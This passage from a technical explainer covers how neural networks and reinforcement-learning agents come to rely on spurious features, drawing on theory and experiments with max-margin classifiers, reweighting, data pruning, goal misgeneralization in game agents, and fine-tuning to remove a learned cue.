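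- a − b ≥ 1 for a clear bird on an unusual one.

Without the background, this takes a = 5. The smallest weights that work are a = 1.67 and b = 0.67, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It classifies every training image correctly, but it misclassifies a blurred waterbird on land, where the margin is 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33. The classifier with a = 5 and b = 0 classifies that image correctly.

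A single blurred bird on an unusual background adds the condition 0.2a − b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet every condition become a = 5 and b = 0. The conflicting images therefore need to cover the same range of difficulty as the aligned ones. Randomising half the photographs raises the expected number of conflicting images to 275 and lowers the chance that none of them is blurred from 78% to 25%.

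Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let W be the size of the smallest weights that reach a margin of 1 on all training images using only core features, and let R·W be the size needed for the conflicting images alone. For a spurious feature with values ±1, their proof gives

1 − √(4R² + 1/W²) ≤ b ≤ 1/R − 1,

where the lower limit applies if it is positive and the aligned images alone need weights of size W, as they do here. With W = 5 and R = 0.2, b has to lie between 0.55 and 4. If the conflicting images are as hard as the whole dataset, then R = 1 and b must be zero.

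On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found that the necessary weights grew with the number of training images. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain rarer, harder images, but they have not established the cause. When they added a two-valued cue to the digits and reversed it at test time, the max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as p rose from 0.5 to 1.

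Weak cues can also add up. Suppose 10,000 background details each independently agree with the label 55% of the time. With 1,000 training images, their sum almost certainly separates the two classes. By another of the paper's bounds, the max-margin classifier then gives the details at least five times as much weight as a perfect core feature of the same size. Randomising whole backgrounds counters this well, because the summed details then indicate the wrong class in about half of the randomised images and no longer separate the classes.

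A feature can reduce a network's accuracy even when it has no obvious correlation with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal. The network's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when every test image was green. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. This is a reason to include many examples of each value when randomising a feature, as well as making the values independent of the label.

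### Early reliance fades slowly

If every bird is equally clear, the max-margin classifier ignores the background at any p below 1. Training still takes a very long time to get there, and this delay is what Nagarajan and colleagues call statistical skew. They solve the case exactly for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss. Starting from zero weights and taking tiny steps, after training time t

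- a + b = ln(1 + 2pt)
- a − b = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table shows b/a calculated from these formulas, where b/a is the weight on the background divided by the weight on the bird. The last column uses a different loss, explained below.

| Training time t | p = 0.95 | Half randomised | Nine tenths randomised | p = 0.95, fixed-margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
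| 100 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In this example, the weight on the background rises towards ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 at p = 0.95, and never shrinks. The weight on the bird grows only with the logarithm of time. Training on the unmixed data takes more than 20,000 times as long to reach the ratio that training on half-randomised data reaches at t = 100.

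Since a is always larger than b, this classifier gets every image right as long as the birds are equally clear. Its reliance on the background causes errors when a bird is partly hidden. If the bird's core value drops to 0.5, the classifier mislabels it on an unusual background whenever b/a is above 0.5. On the unmixed data, b/a is still above 0.5 at t = 10.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for more complicated core features, the ratio falls in proportion to 1/ln t if the bird is equally hard to recognise in aligned and conflicting images. The ratio falls more slowly when p is larger.

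One experiment tested the effect of statistical skew on neural networks without introducing geometric skew. It started with two copies of every image, one with the cue pointing to the right label and one with it pointing to a wrong label. The aligned copies were then duplicated until they outnumbered the conflicting ones ten to one. Because duplication adds no new images, it leaves the max-margin problem unchanged. It still made the networks more sensitive to changes in the cue, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

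Longer training and a more even mixture both reduce statistical skew, and changing the loss can also help. Cross-entropy rewards larger margins without limit, but its gradient shrinks as images are classified correctly, so little remains to undo what the network learned early. The last column of the table uses the loss (margin − 1)², which penalises margins above 1 as well as below. Once an aligned image's margin exceeds 1, training on that image also lowers the background's weight, and reliance disappears quickly. This works so well only because every bird is equally clear. If some birds are blurred, the bird alone can't give every image a margin of 1, and the background becomes useful again.

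### Large models can memorise the exceptions

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that larger models relied more on the spurious feature when trained with joint reweighting, which gives every combination of label and spurious feature the same total weight. They varied the model's size up to and beyond the point where it fits every training image, a condition known as overparameterisation.

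On the CelebA hair-colour task, their smallest network reached 74.4% accuracy in its worst group. The large networks classified every training image correctly but scored below 40% in the worst group. On Waterbirds, they trained a simple classifier on top of a fixed network and varied the number of inputs to the classifier. The best version, with 90 inputs, reached 73.4% worst-group accuracy, while versions that fitted all the training data reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy rose with model size on both datasets. Without reweighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size.

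Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A large model can classify most training images by their background and memorise the few that conflict with it, using details that appear in no other image. This fits the training data, but the memorised details don't help the model classify new images.

In an invented example, the bird is a faint feature of size 0.1 and the background is a feature of size 1. Each photograph also has a unique detail of size 1, such as a scratch. A small model cannot use these details, so it needs the bird to get the conflicting images right, and its max-margin solution ignores the background. A large model can put weight on all of these details. The table gives the large model's max-margin solution for different training sets. A new photograph has no memorised detail, so its margin is the bird's contribution plus or minus the background's.

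| Aligned + conflicting images | From the bird | From the background | Margin, new aligned image | Margin, new conflicting image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 995 + 5 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.65 |
| 950 + 50 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 725 + 275 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 50 + 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 + 5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the background predicts the label in 995 photographs and conflicts with it in five, the model can fit them all by using the background and memorising the five exceptions. With 50 exceptions it would have to memorise more, so it uses the bird more.

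Reweighting does not change any of these rows. The model still needs a margin of at least 1 on every training image, however much each image counts in the average loss. Weights affect the path of training, but a large linear model trained for long enough reaches the same solution. Subsampling changes the outcome because it removes most of the aligned images that made the background useful. Cutting 950 + 50 images to 50 + 50 reduces the background's contribution to zero, but it also lowers the bird's contribution from 0.66 to 0.50 because there are fewer images to learn the bird from. At 5 + 5, the model has learned so little about birds that a small disturbance could change its answer.

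Sagawa and colleagues found the same contrast in their experiments. A large model trained on a subsample of less than 5% of the data did about as well, on average and in the worst group, as a small model trained with reweighting on all of it. Idrissi and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for subsampling on Waterbirds, perhaps because their tuning favoured settings that limit memorisation. A stronger penalty on large weights has a similar effect. It improved worst-group accuracy in Sagawa and colleagues' large models, though average accuracy fell.

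Their simulations also show when large models stop doing worse than small ones. They generated 3,000 training samples, 90% of them aligned, in which the spurious features were much less noisy than the core features. Large models misclassified about 55% of the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting samples, large models did better than all the small ones. They were also no worse than small models when the spurious features carried less information than the core features. Randomising the feature in every image, where possible, therefore allows a large model to be trained on all the data.

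### A shortcut can hold back a harder feature

Memorisation requires a fixed set of images. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) rule it out in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* by giving the network new samples at every training step, and they still find lasting reliance on the spurious feature.

Each of their samples is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so a network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ = 1 − p of samples, called conflicting samples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output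 weight.

Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as its output weight, so that every neuron uses the shortcut in the helpful direction.
2. The weight on the shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start with an initial push that is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answers follow the shortcut.
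3. In the last and longest phase, aligned samples already have large margins and contribute little to further learning. The shortcut's growth slows down, and the XOR weights hardly grow at all.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this continues if the conflicting share, λ, shrinks faster than 1/log d as d increases. They train the network for about as long as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. With high probability, accuracy then approaches 100% on aligned samples and 0% on conflicting ones. The result describes a limit, so it doesn't give a usable threshold for a particular dataset.

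When the conflicting share stays constant as d grows, they have simulations and a simplified calculation for one neuron, which they call preliminary evidence. In the calculation, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ). This is the evidence that the feature carries for an ideal predictor, 2.94 at λ = 0.05. From then on the conflicting samples still contribute to learning, and the XOR weight grows until it overtakes the shortcut's weight after a time of roughly

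log(√g/w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), with g = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the XOR weight at the start of this stage. For w₀ = 0.001, the time is 571 units at λ = 0.001, 84 at λ = 0.01 and 27 at λ = 0.05. If all the original samples are aligned, randomising 0.2%, 2% and 10% of them produces these three values of λ. A few randomised samples can therefore decide whether the core feature appears within a realistic training run. The formula is unsuitable for shares of conflicting samples above about 18%, where it predicts slower learning as the shortcut weakens. This happens because the calculation ties the neuron's output weight to the size of its shortcut weight.

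In the simulations, with d = 100 and ten neurons, several neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps when the conflicting share was large enough. The network then classified both aligned and conflicting samples correctly, but other neurons still carried the shortcut. A larger conflicting share produced more XOR neurons.

This division suggests why Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining only the final layer on balanced data can work. The new layer can give more weight to the neurons that carry the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also point out that when a method trains a network briefly and treats its mistakes as conflicting samples, those mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut if training stops before the shortcut dominates. The shortcut's initial growth is proportional to 1/2 − λ, so balancing the data slows it. The quantity 1/2 − λ equals (2p − 1)/2, which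 has the same imbalance factor as Fazla and Hashemi's formula.

### Larger training steps

These analyses assume small training steps, and larger steps can weaken a network's reliance on the spurious feature. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They trained several kinds of network on images with artificial cues that conflicted with the label in 2.5% or 10% of samples, usually until the network classified every training image correctly. Higher learning rates consistently gave higher accuracy on test data without the correlation. They found a similar pattern in accuracy on the worst-performing groups of CelebA and Waterbirds.

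Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make a network's outputs more extreme early in training, while it still follows the spurious feature. The network then makes very confident mistakes on conflicting samples, which come to make up most of the loss. Suppose a network uses only the background and has a margin of k on aligned images and −k on conflicting ones. At p = 0.95, the conflicting images produce 18% of the total loss when k = 1, 77% when k = 3 and 99% when k = 6. The effect resembles giving the conflicting images more weight, without requiring anyone to identify them.

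The same example suggests why step size matters. The two groups' pushes on the background weight cancel at k = log(p/(1 − p)), or 2.94. Small steps approach this balance gradually and stay close to it, but a large step can overshoot it, and the conflicting images then push the weight back down.

Across datasets, test accuracy was higher when conflicting samples reached a larger peak share of the loss during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a high learning rate changes many other things about training. Compared with batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two other training methods, high learning rates did as well or better on a combination of robustness, use of core features and compressibility. Adding weight penalties sometimes improved the results further. Raising the learning rate eventually makes training unstable, and if p = 1 there are no conflicting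 images to make mistakes on.

### Conditions for dropping the feature

For someone deciding how many images to randomise, these results lead to several conditions:

- The easier the spurious feature is compared with the core one, the larger the randomised share has to be. At p = 0.95, the core feature starts faster above a share of 0.44 if the spurious feature is twice as strong, and above 0.89 if it is ten times as strong. If it is less than 1.11 times as strong, the core feature starts faster without any randomised samples.
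- The number and variety of conflicting images matter as well as their share. In the example with memorised details, a large model trained on 1,000 photographs needs at least 25 conflicting ones to get new conflicting images right. If the bird is half as visible, it needs 90.
- Longer training helps when the core feature is still catching up, as in the XOR task. On a fixed dataset, a large model may use the extra time to memorise exceptions. Worst-group accuracy on images kept out of training can show which is happening.
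- Reweighting suits models that are too small, or too strongly regularised, to fit every training image. For a model that fits them all, subsampling is more reliable, and making new conflicting images is better still because it doesn't discard data.

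## How large the debiased share must be in practice

The share needed depends on how much easier the spurious feature is to learn than the intended one. People rarely know this, so researchers have trained new models at several shares and compared the results. In one video game, randomising 2% of the levels was enough for a large improvement. In one image task, a network trained with 5% conflicting images was still 35 percentage points less accurate than one trained on unbiased data.

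### Coloured digits and corrupted images

Nam and colleagues varied the share of conflicting images in two tasks with ten classes each. In one, each handwritten digit has a usual colour, and in the other, each CIFAR-10 object class has a usual image corruption, such as noise or blur. A random colour matches the digit's usual colour one time in ten, so randomising the colours of 5.6% of the images in a fully aligned dataset would produce 5% conflicting images.

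The test images contain every combination of label and spurious feature equally often, so a network that followed only the colour would score 10%. The table compares ordinary training with a method that gives rare samples more weight.

| Conflicting share | Digits, ordinary | Digits, reweighted | Objects, ordinary | Objects, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 17.9% | 31.7% |
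| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 22.7% | 41.4% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 45.2% | 60.0% |
| Unbiased data | 96.4% | – | 80.0% | – |

Neither task has a threshold above which the problem disappears. On the digit task, ordinary training gains 15 points when the debiased share rises from 0.5% to 1%, and another 12 when it rises to 2%. On the object task, the same increases add 5 and 7 points, and most of the improvement would have to come from shares above 5%.

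The reweighting method trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased. Its loss multiplies the usual gradient for each image by p^q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. With q = 0.7, an image at 90% keeps 93% of its gradient and an image at 10% keeps only 20%, so this network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The main network then gives each image the weight

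W = L_biased / (L_biased + L_main),

where the two L's are the networks' ordinary losses on that image. Suppose the biased network gives the right label of an oddly coloured 3 a probability of 2%, and the main network gives it 50%. The weight is 0.85. For a 3 in its usual colour, with probabilities of 99% and 90%, it is 0.09. If these weights were typical, conflicting images that make up 1% of the data would receive 9% of the total weight.

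In both tasks, reweighted training with 0.5% conflicting images scored about the same as ordinary training with 2%. It still fell far short of training on unbiased data, because reweighting adds no new images. The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, so 0.5% is only about 30 images per digit.

At a share of 0.5%, a method that uses the colour labels to identify the conflicting images and concentrate on the worst group scored 59.7% on the digits, slightly below the method without labels. The main problem at such low shares is therefore probably having too few conflicting images, rather than finding them.

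### When extra weight does harm

The benchmarks above suit reweighting because every image has a biased colour or corruption. Kuang and colleagues tested the same method on versions of both tasks in which the bias was weaker, rarer or absent.

| Bias in the training data | Digits, ordinary | Digits, reweighted | Objects, ordinary | Objects, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in every image | 53.4% | 64.6% | 35.4% | 39.0% |
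| Strong, in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% | 65.1% | 54.1% |
| Weak, in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% | 64.3% | 55.4% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% |

When most images are bias-neutral, the biased network learns to classify them too. Its loss on them is then low, so they get little weight, and the main network learns too little from the images most useful for learning to recognise digits.

Kuang and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle patches of each image while training the biased network, which destroys the shapes but keeps the colours. With a strong but rare bias, shuffling raised average accuracy on the digits from 63.3% to 89.1%, about the same as ordinary training. Accuracy on conflicting digits was 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for ordinary training. On the objects, average accuracy stayed below that of ordinary training in all three milder cases.

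Results on natural datasets were mixed. A related method, which trains a second network with extra weight on the first network's mistakes, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on celebrity faces but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Checking how many samples carry the spurious feature is therefore worthwhile before giving rare samples more weight.

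### A few hard samples can create most of the reliance

The damage can also be hard to predict from the share of affected samples. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through the middle of 100 CIFAR-10 training images from one class, which made up 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set. At test time they drew the same line on every image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

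They chose the 100 images by difficulty, measured before adding the line as a network's error on each image early in training. The network made almost none of these mistakes when the line was on the 100 easiest images, but misclassified almost every test image with a line when the line was on the 100 hardest. Across the groups in between, reliance on the line grew more than proportionally with difficulty.

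With easy images, the network used the line during the first half of training and later stopped, but with hard images its reliance stayed the same or grew. The logistic loss may explain this, because an image's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives the right label. That factor is 0.01 for an image the network gets right with 99% confidence, and 0.7 for one where the right label has a probability of 30%. A single hard image can therefore strengthen the network's reliance on the line as much as 70 easy ones.

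Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in photographs of faces. The task was to tell men from women, and in the training data 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Leaving out the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, but leaving out up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not help.

These experiments tested deletion, but they suggest randomising the hardest samples first. Suppose 1,000 aligned photographs include 50 with a bird that is hard to recognise. If we pick 100 photographs by chance and randomise their backgrounds, we change about five of those 50, while picking the hardest 100 changes all of them. Randomising should also help in a way that deletion cannot, because it can put a hard bird on an unusual background, and images like that stopped the max-margin classifier from using the background in the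 earlier example. But some images are hard because their labels are wrong, and changing the background doesn't correct the label.

Hard samples are more difficult to find when the spurious feature is strong. A blurred waterbird on a lake has a low loss because the model can classify it from the lake. Mulchandani and Kim found that nearly all the images with a strong spurious feature were in the easier half of the training set, so picking the images with the highest loss would mostly select images without the feature. Measuring difficulty with the feature absent avoids this problem. They did so by ranking the images before adding the spurious line.

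For datasets with strong correlations, using group labels to delete the hardest samples within each aligned group raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.1% on MultiNLI.

All of these networks trained without the troublesome samples from the start. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports much less success with deleting them after training. Another 70 passes through the remaining data left reliance on the spurious feature about as strong as before.

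### A coin at the end of the level

A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from numerical rewards for its actions instead of labelled examples, can also learn to use a spurious feature, such as the reward's usual location. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) studied agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

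Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

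The failure was much rarer in agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels, and larger shares reduced it further. The agents trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000.

To distinguish this failure from a lack of skill, the researchers counted how often each agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. They also estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Even the agent trained without randomly placed coins missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin were invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

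The agent's actor, which chooses moves, and its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different spurious features. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Moving the coin makes both features unreliable, so the experimenter doesn't have to know which one the agent uses.

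In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time. This matches the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers.

### Spreading the goal over a wider area

An experimenter can also randomise the goal's position in every level but keep it within a limited region. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, with sizes from 1 to 16. The mouse did better with cheese anywhere in the maze when the training region was larger, but it kept using location until the region was quite large.

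A high share of conflicting levels can therefore still not be enough. In an open region of 3 × 3 squares, the cheese would be outside the exact corner in eight levels out of nine. But a mouse that heads for the corner and looks for cheese only when it gets close would still do well in every training level. The new values have to vary widely enough that such strategies fail.

Less randomisation was enough in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in the last part of the level, at positions spaced 10% of the level's length apart. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20%, the agent learned to collect coins throughout the level. The results are averages over ten training runs.

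The difference from the maze may arise because heading for the usual goal location is a worse way to reach the goal in CoinRun. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end has often passed the coin already and has to go back for it, whereas a mouse that heads for the corner still moves towards cheese placed nearby. Neither study tested this explanation, and the two also used different training algorithms.

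### When a wrong goal is nearly optimal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) relates the necessary share to how well training optimises the reward. It calls a level distinguishing if an agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can lose reward there. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. The total reward in a level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the optimisation error ε is how far the trained agent's average reward may fall below the best possible.

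They prove that if α ≤ ε, some agent within ε of the best possible average pursues the wrong goal in every level. Such an agent can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If 2% of levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.05 of the best possible average, it could produce an agent with the wrong goal.

The theorem is about what is possible, and doesn't predict which agent training will produce. Nor does a share above ε guarantee success. If the wrong goal costs an average of L in each distinguishing level, the average loss over all levels is αL, and the agent stays within the error as long as

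α ≤ ε/L.

When a mistake costs only a tenth of the reward, the wrong goal can therefore survive at ten times the share.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. They first used domain randomisation, mixing ordinary and distinguishing training levels in fixed proportions. They tried shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%.

| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
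|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the last game, the mouse needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward for doing so. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

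Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they headed for the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use, so they had the skills but had learned the wrong goal. At a share of 1%, the agent in the corner game still learned to go to the corner, even though it spent about 2 million of its 200 million training steps in distinguishing levels.

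### Choosing the levels where the agent does badly

A training program can select levels with high regret instead of using a fixed mixture. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program trains it on more of those levels. As the agent improves on them, its regret falls and the program selects other levels.

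Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable comes within ε of the best possible reward in the levels it meets later. The proof holds for any distinguishing share, but it assumes that the program can produce all the relevant levels and finds the worst ones, and that the agent can see everything relevant about the level.

Two practical versions worked in the corner game at a distinguishing share of 1%, where fixed randomisation failed. One draws levels from the original mixture, keeps the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. The other also creates new levels by making small edits to the ones it keeps, such as adding a wall.

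The results depended on how the program estimated regret. When it calculated the best possible reward exactly, the version with edits worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. This calculation is usually impossible outside simple games, so the practical alternative is to use the best reward the agent has achieved in the level.

This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. In levels with only three chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so its best past reward was low, which made its regret seem low too. The program with edits then neglected the levels the agent most needed and did worse than fixed randomisation.

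If the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the program could train on them only by creating them through its edits. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it do this in the corner game by moving the cheese, the agent learned the right goal even with no distinguishing levels in the mixture.

Selecting levels for low reward instead of high regret doesn't work. In the corner game, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels that such a program kept, so the agent learned almost nothing. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no agent could do better. The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to run as fixed randomisation, since they also have to play levels just to estimate regret.

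### Why no single percentage transfers

Part of the variation comes from how easy the spurious feature is to learn, as the growth-rate formula in the previous section suggests. Nam and colleagues found the same asymmetry with corrupted images as with coloured digits, and only the task of naming the object needed more than 1% conflicting images. Compared with training on unbiased data, training with that share reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 22.7% for naming the object, but only from 99.6% to 98.3% for naming the corruption.

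Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly varied how easy a feature was to pick up. In the dish game, the agent's input is a stack of grids that mark the positions of objects. In their main experiments, they marked the cheese in one grid and the dish in six identical ones, which made the dish more prominent. With only one grid for the dish, fixed randomisation worked fairly well even at small shares, but it failed much more often when they added grids. The threshold of about 1% therefore depends on how the game is presented to the agent.

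The required share also depends on how much reward a mistake loses. In the dish game, reaching the dish first ends the level, so the mouse loses the whole reward. In the game with keys and chests, extra keys mostly cause delay, and each step of delay reduces the value of a later reward by 0.1%, so opening a chest 20 steps late loses about 2% of its value. By the formula α ≤ ε/L, with ε = 0.002, a goal that loses 2% of the reward can survive when up to 10% of levels are distinguishing, while one that loses all of it can survive only up to 0.2%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why the game with keys needed more distinguishing levels.

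The corner game needed about ten times as large a debiased share as the dish game, possibly because the corner is easier to learn. The corner never moves, whereas the mouse has to find the dish again in each level. The reward at stake doesn't explain the difference, since the mouse can lose all of it in either game.

The length of training also changes the threshold. In the dish game, a share of 0.1% was too small to teach the agent the right goal in 200 million steps, but the agent gradually learned it when training continued. At lower shares, the agent still did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million. Because the game keeps producing new levels, there is little risk that the agent will memorise exceptions during longer training.

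Published percentages also measure different things. In CoinRun, 2% refers to levels with a randomly placed coin, and some of those coins still lie in the agent's path. In Nam and colleagues' tables, 2% refers to images whose spurious feature definitely conflicts with the label. The standard for success varies too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, while Langosco and colleagues report a great improvement that continued at higher shares.

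For a new task, the most reliable way to choose the debiased share is to run a small-scale experiment. This could involve training models with 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the samples randomised, then measuring how much each model relies on the spurious feature, using separate test samples in which that feature's values are random. If reliance is still falling between 20% and 50%, even 50% may be too little. The test samples should include hard cases and the full range of feature values, since a model can pass when the bird is clear or the cheese is nearby and still fail on other samples.

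## Removing a correlation that a trained model has already learned

The experiments in the previous section trained a new model on each mixture. Often a model already exists, and retraining it from scratch would cost too much or lose what it learned from a larger dataset. Someone who finds that it relies on the background can instead fine-tune it, which means continuing its training, on corrected images. The same images can affect a trained model very differently from a new one, because the trained model already relies on the background and gets most answers right.

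### Why the order of training matters

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the problem with a linear classifier. For an image with features x and a label y coded as 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is

(σ(w·x) − y) · x,

where w stands for the weights and σ(w·x) for the predicted probability of label 1. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to this quantity. If a feature is zero in every new image, its weight never changes. The change is also small when the prediction is already nearly right.

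The running example shows both effects. Suppose we train the score a·c + b·s on data with p = 0.95, again using the exponential loss and tiny steps. We then correct it for 100 units of training time. The table gives b, the weight on the background.

| First training | b before correction | Cue-free images | Half original, half randomised | Randomised | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 | −2.65 |
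| 100 units | 1.43 | 1.43 | 0.81 | 0.48 | −0.05 |
| 10,000 units | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.38 |

A new model trained on randomised images never uses the background, but a model that has already learned to use it needs time to stop, and it needs more time if its first training was longer. Halving b with randomised images takes about 46 units after a first training of 100 units, and about 4,400 after one of 10,000. The two models rely on the background about equally, but the one trained for longer has a much lower loss and so gets much smaller updates.

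Training on cue-free images does not change b, however long it continues. The weight on the bird grows, from 3.83 to 4.98 in the second row, so the model improves on the new images but still uses the background as it did before. Real networks take larger steps and their weights interact, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

### Fine-tuning on images without the cue

Lubana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a box of 3 × 3 pixels whose position indicated the class. They trained networks on 47,500 images, of which 60% to 90% contained the box. The other images had no box, so the box never indicated a wrong class. They then fine-tuned each network on another 2,500 images without boxes.

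The table shows the results of the four tests described earlier when 90% of the original images had the box. With ten classes, random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | No box | Usual box | Box in random position | Usual box, random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| New last layer only | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
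| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |
| New network, 2,500 images only | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After fine-tuning with small steps, the network recognised nearly two thirds of the objects when there was no box. When there was a box, its answer followed the box, even if the rest of the image showed something else. Steps ten times as large reduced this reliance but left much of it. Still larger steps made the networks ignore the box, but their accuracy on images without one was often poor. Lubana and colleagues compare this to training from scratch, because such large steps destroy most of what the network had learned. The last row shows that a network actually trained from scratch on 2,500 images did not rely on the box, but was 20 points less accurate than the best fine-tuned network.

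With medium steps, reliance was stronger when fewer of the original images had contained the box. Accuracy with the box in random positions was 23.6% when 60% of the original images had it, compared with 49.6% at 90%. A likely reason is that the 60% network had already seen 19,000 images without a box, so it could classify the new images fairly well from the start and they changed it little. When every original image contained the box, even small steps changed how the network classified images. Lubana and colleagues explain that this network had learned nothing useful about the objects and so had to learn a new method.

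Their own remedy starts from an observation about the networks' weights. Take the weights before and after fine-tuning and blend them in various proportions. After ordinary fine-tuning with small or medium steps, the blended networks usually still work well on images with the box, and the two original networks respond to the tests in similar ways. Between a network that uses the box and one that ignores it, the blends have a high loss, which Lubana and colleagues call a barrier. Connectivity-based fine-tuning deliberately creates such a barrier by minimising the sum of three terms:

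- **Classification:** the usual loss on the 2,500 images without the box.
- **Barrier:** the distance between 1 and the loss of a randomly blended network on images with the box. This raises the loss between the old and new weights to about 1 and no further.
- **Invariance:** the squared distance between the network's average representation of images with the box and of images without it, calculated for each class and averaged over the classes.

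The resulting network scored 67.9% without the box, 68.1% with the box in random positions and 13.1% when only the box was informative. Without the barrier term, the usual box still raised accuracy to 89.6%. The invariance term prevents overcorrection. In a task where the cue was a matching picture of clothing, a network trained without this term scored 66% with no cue and 21.2% with the correct cue, so it had learned to go against the cue.

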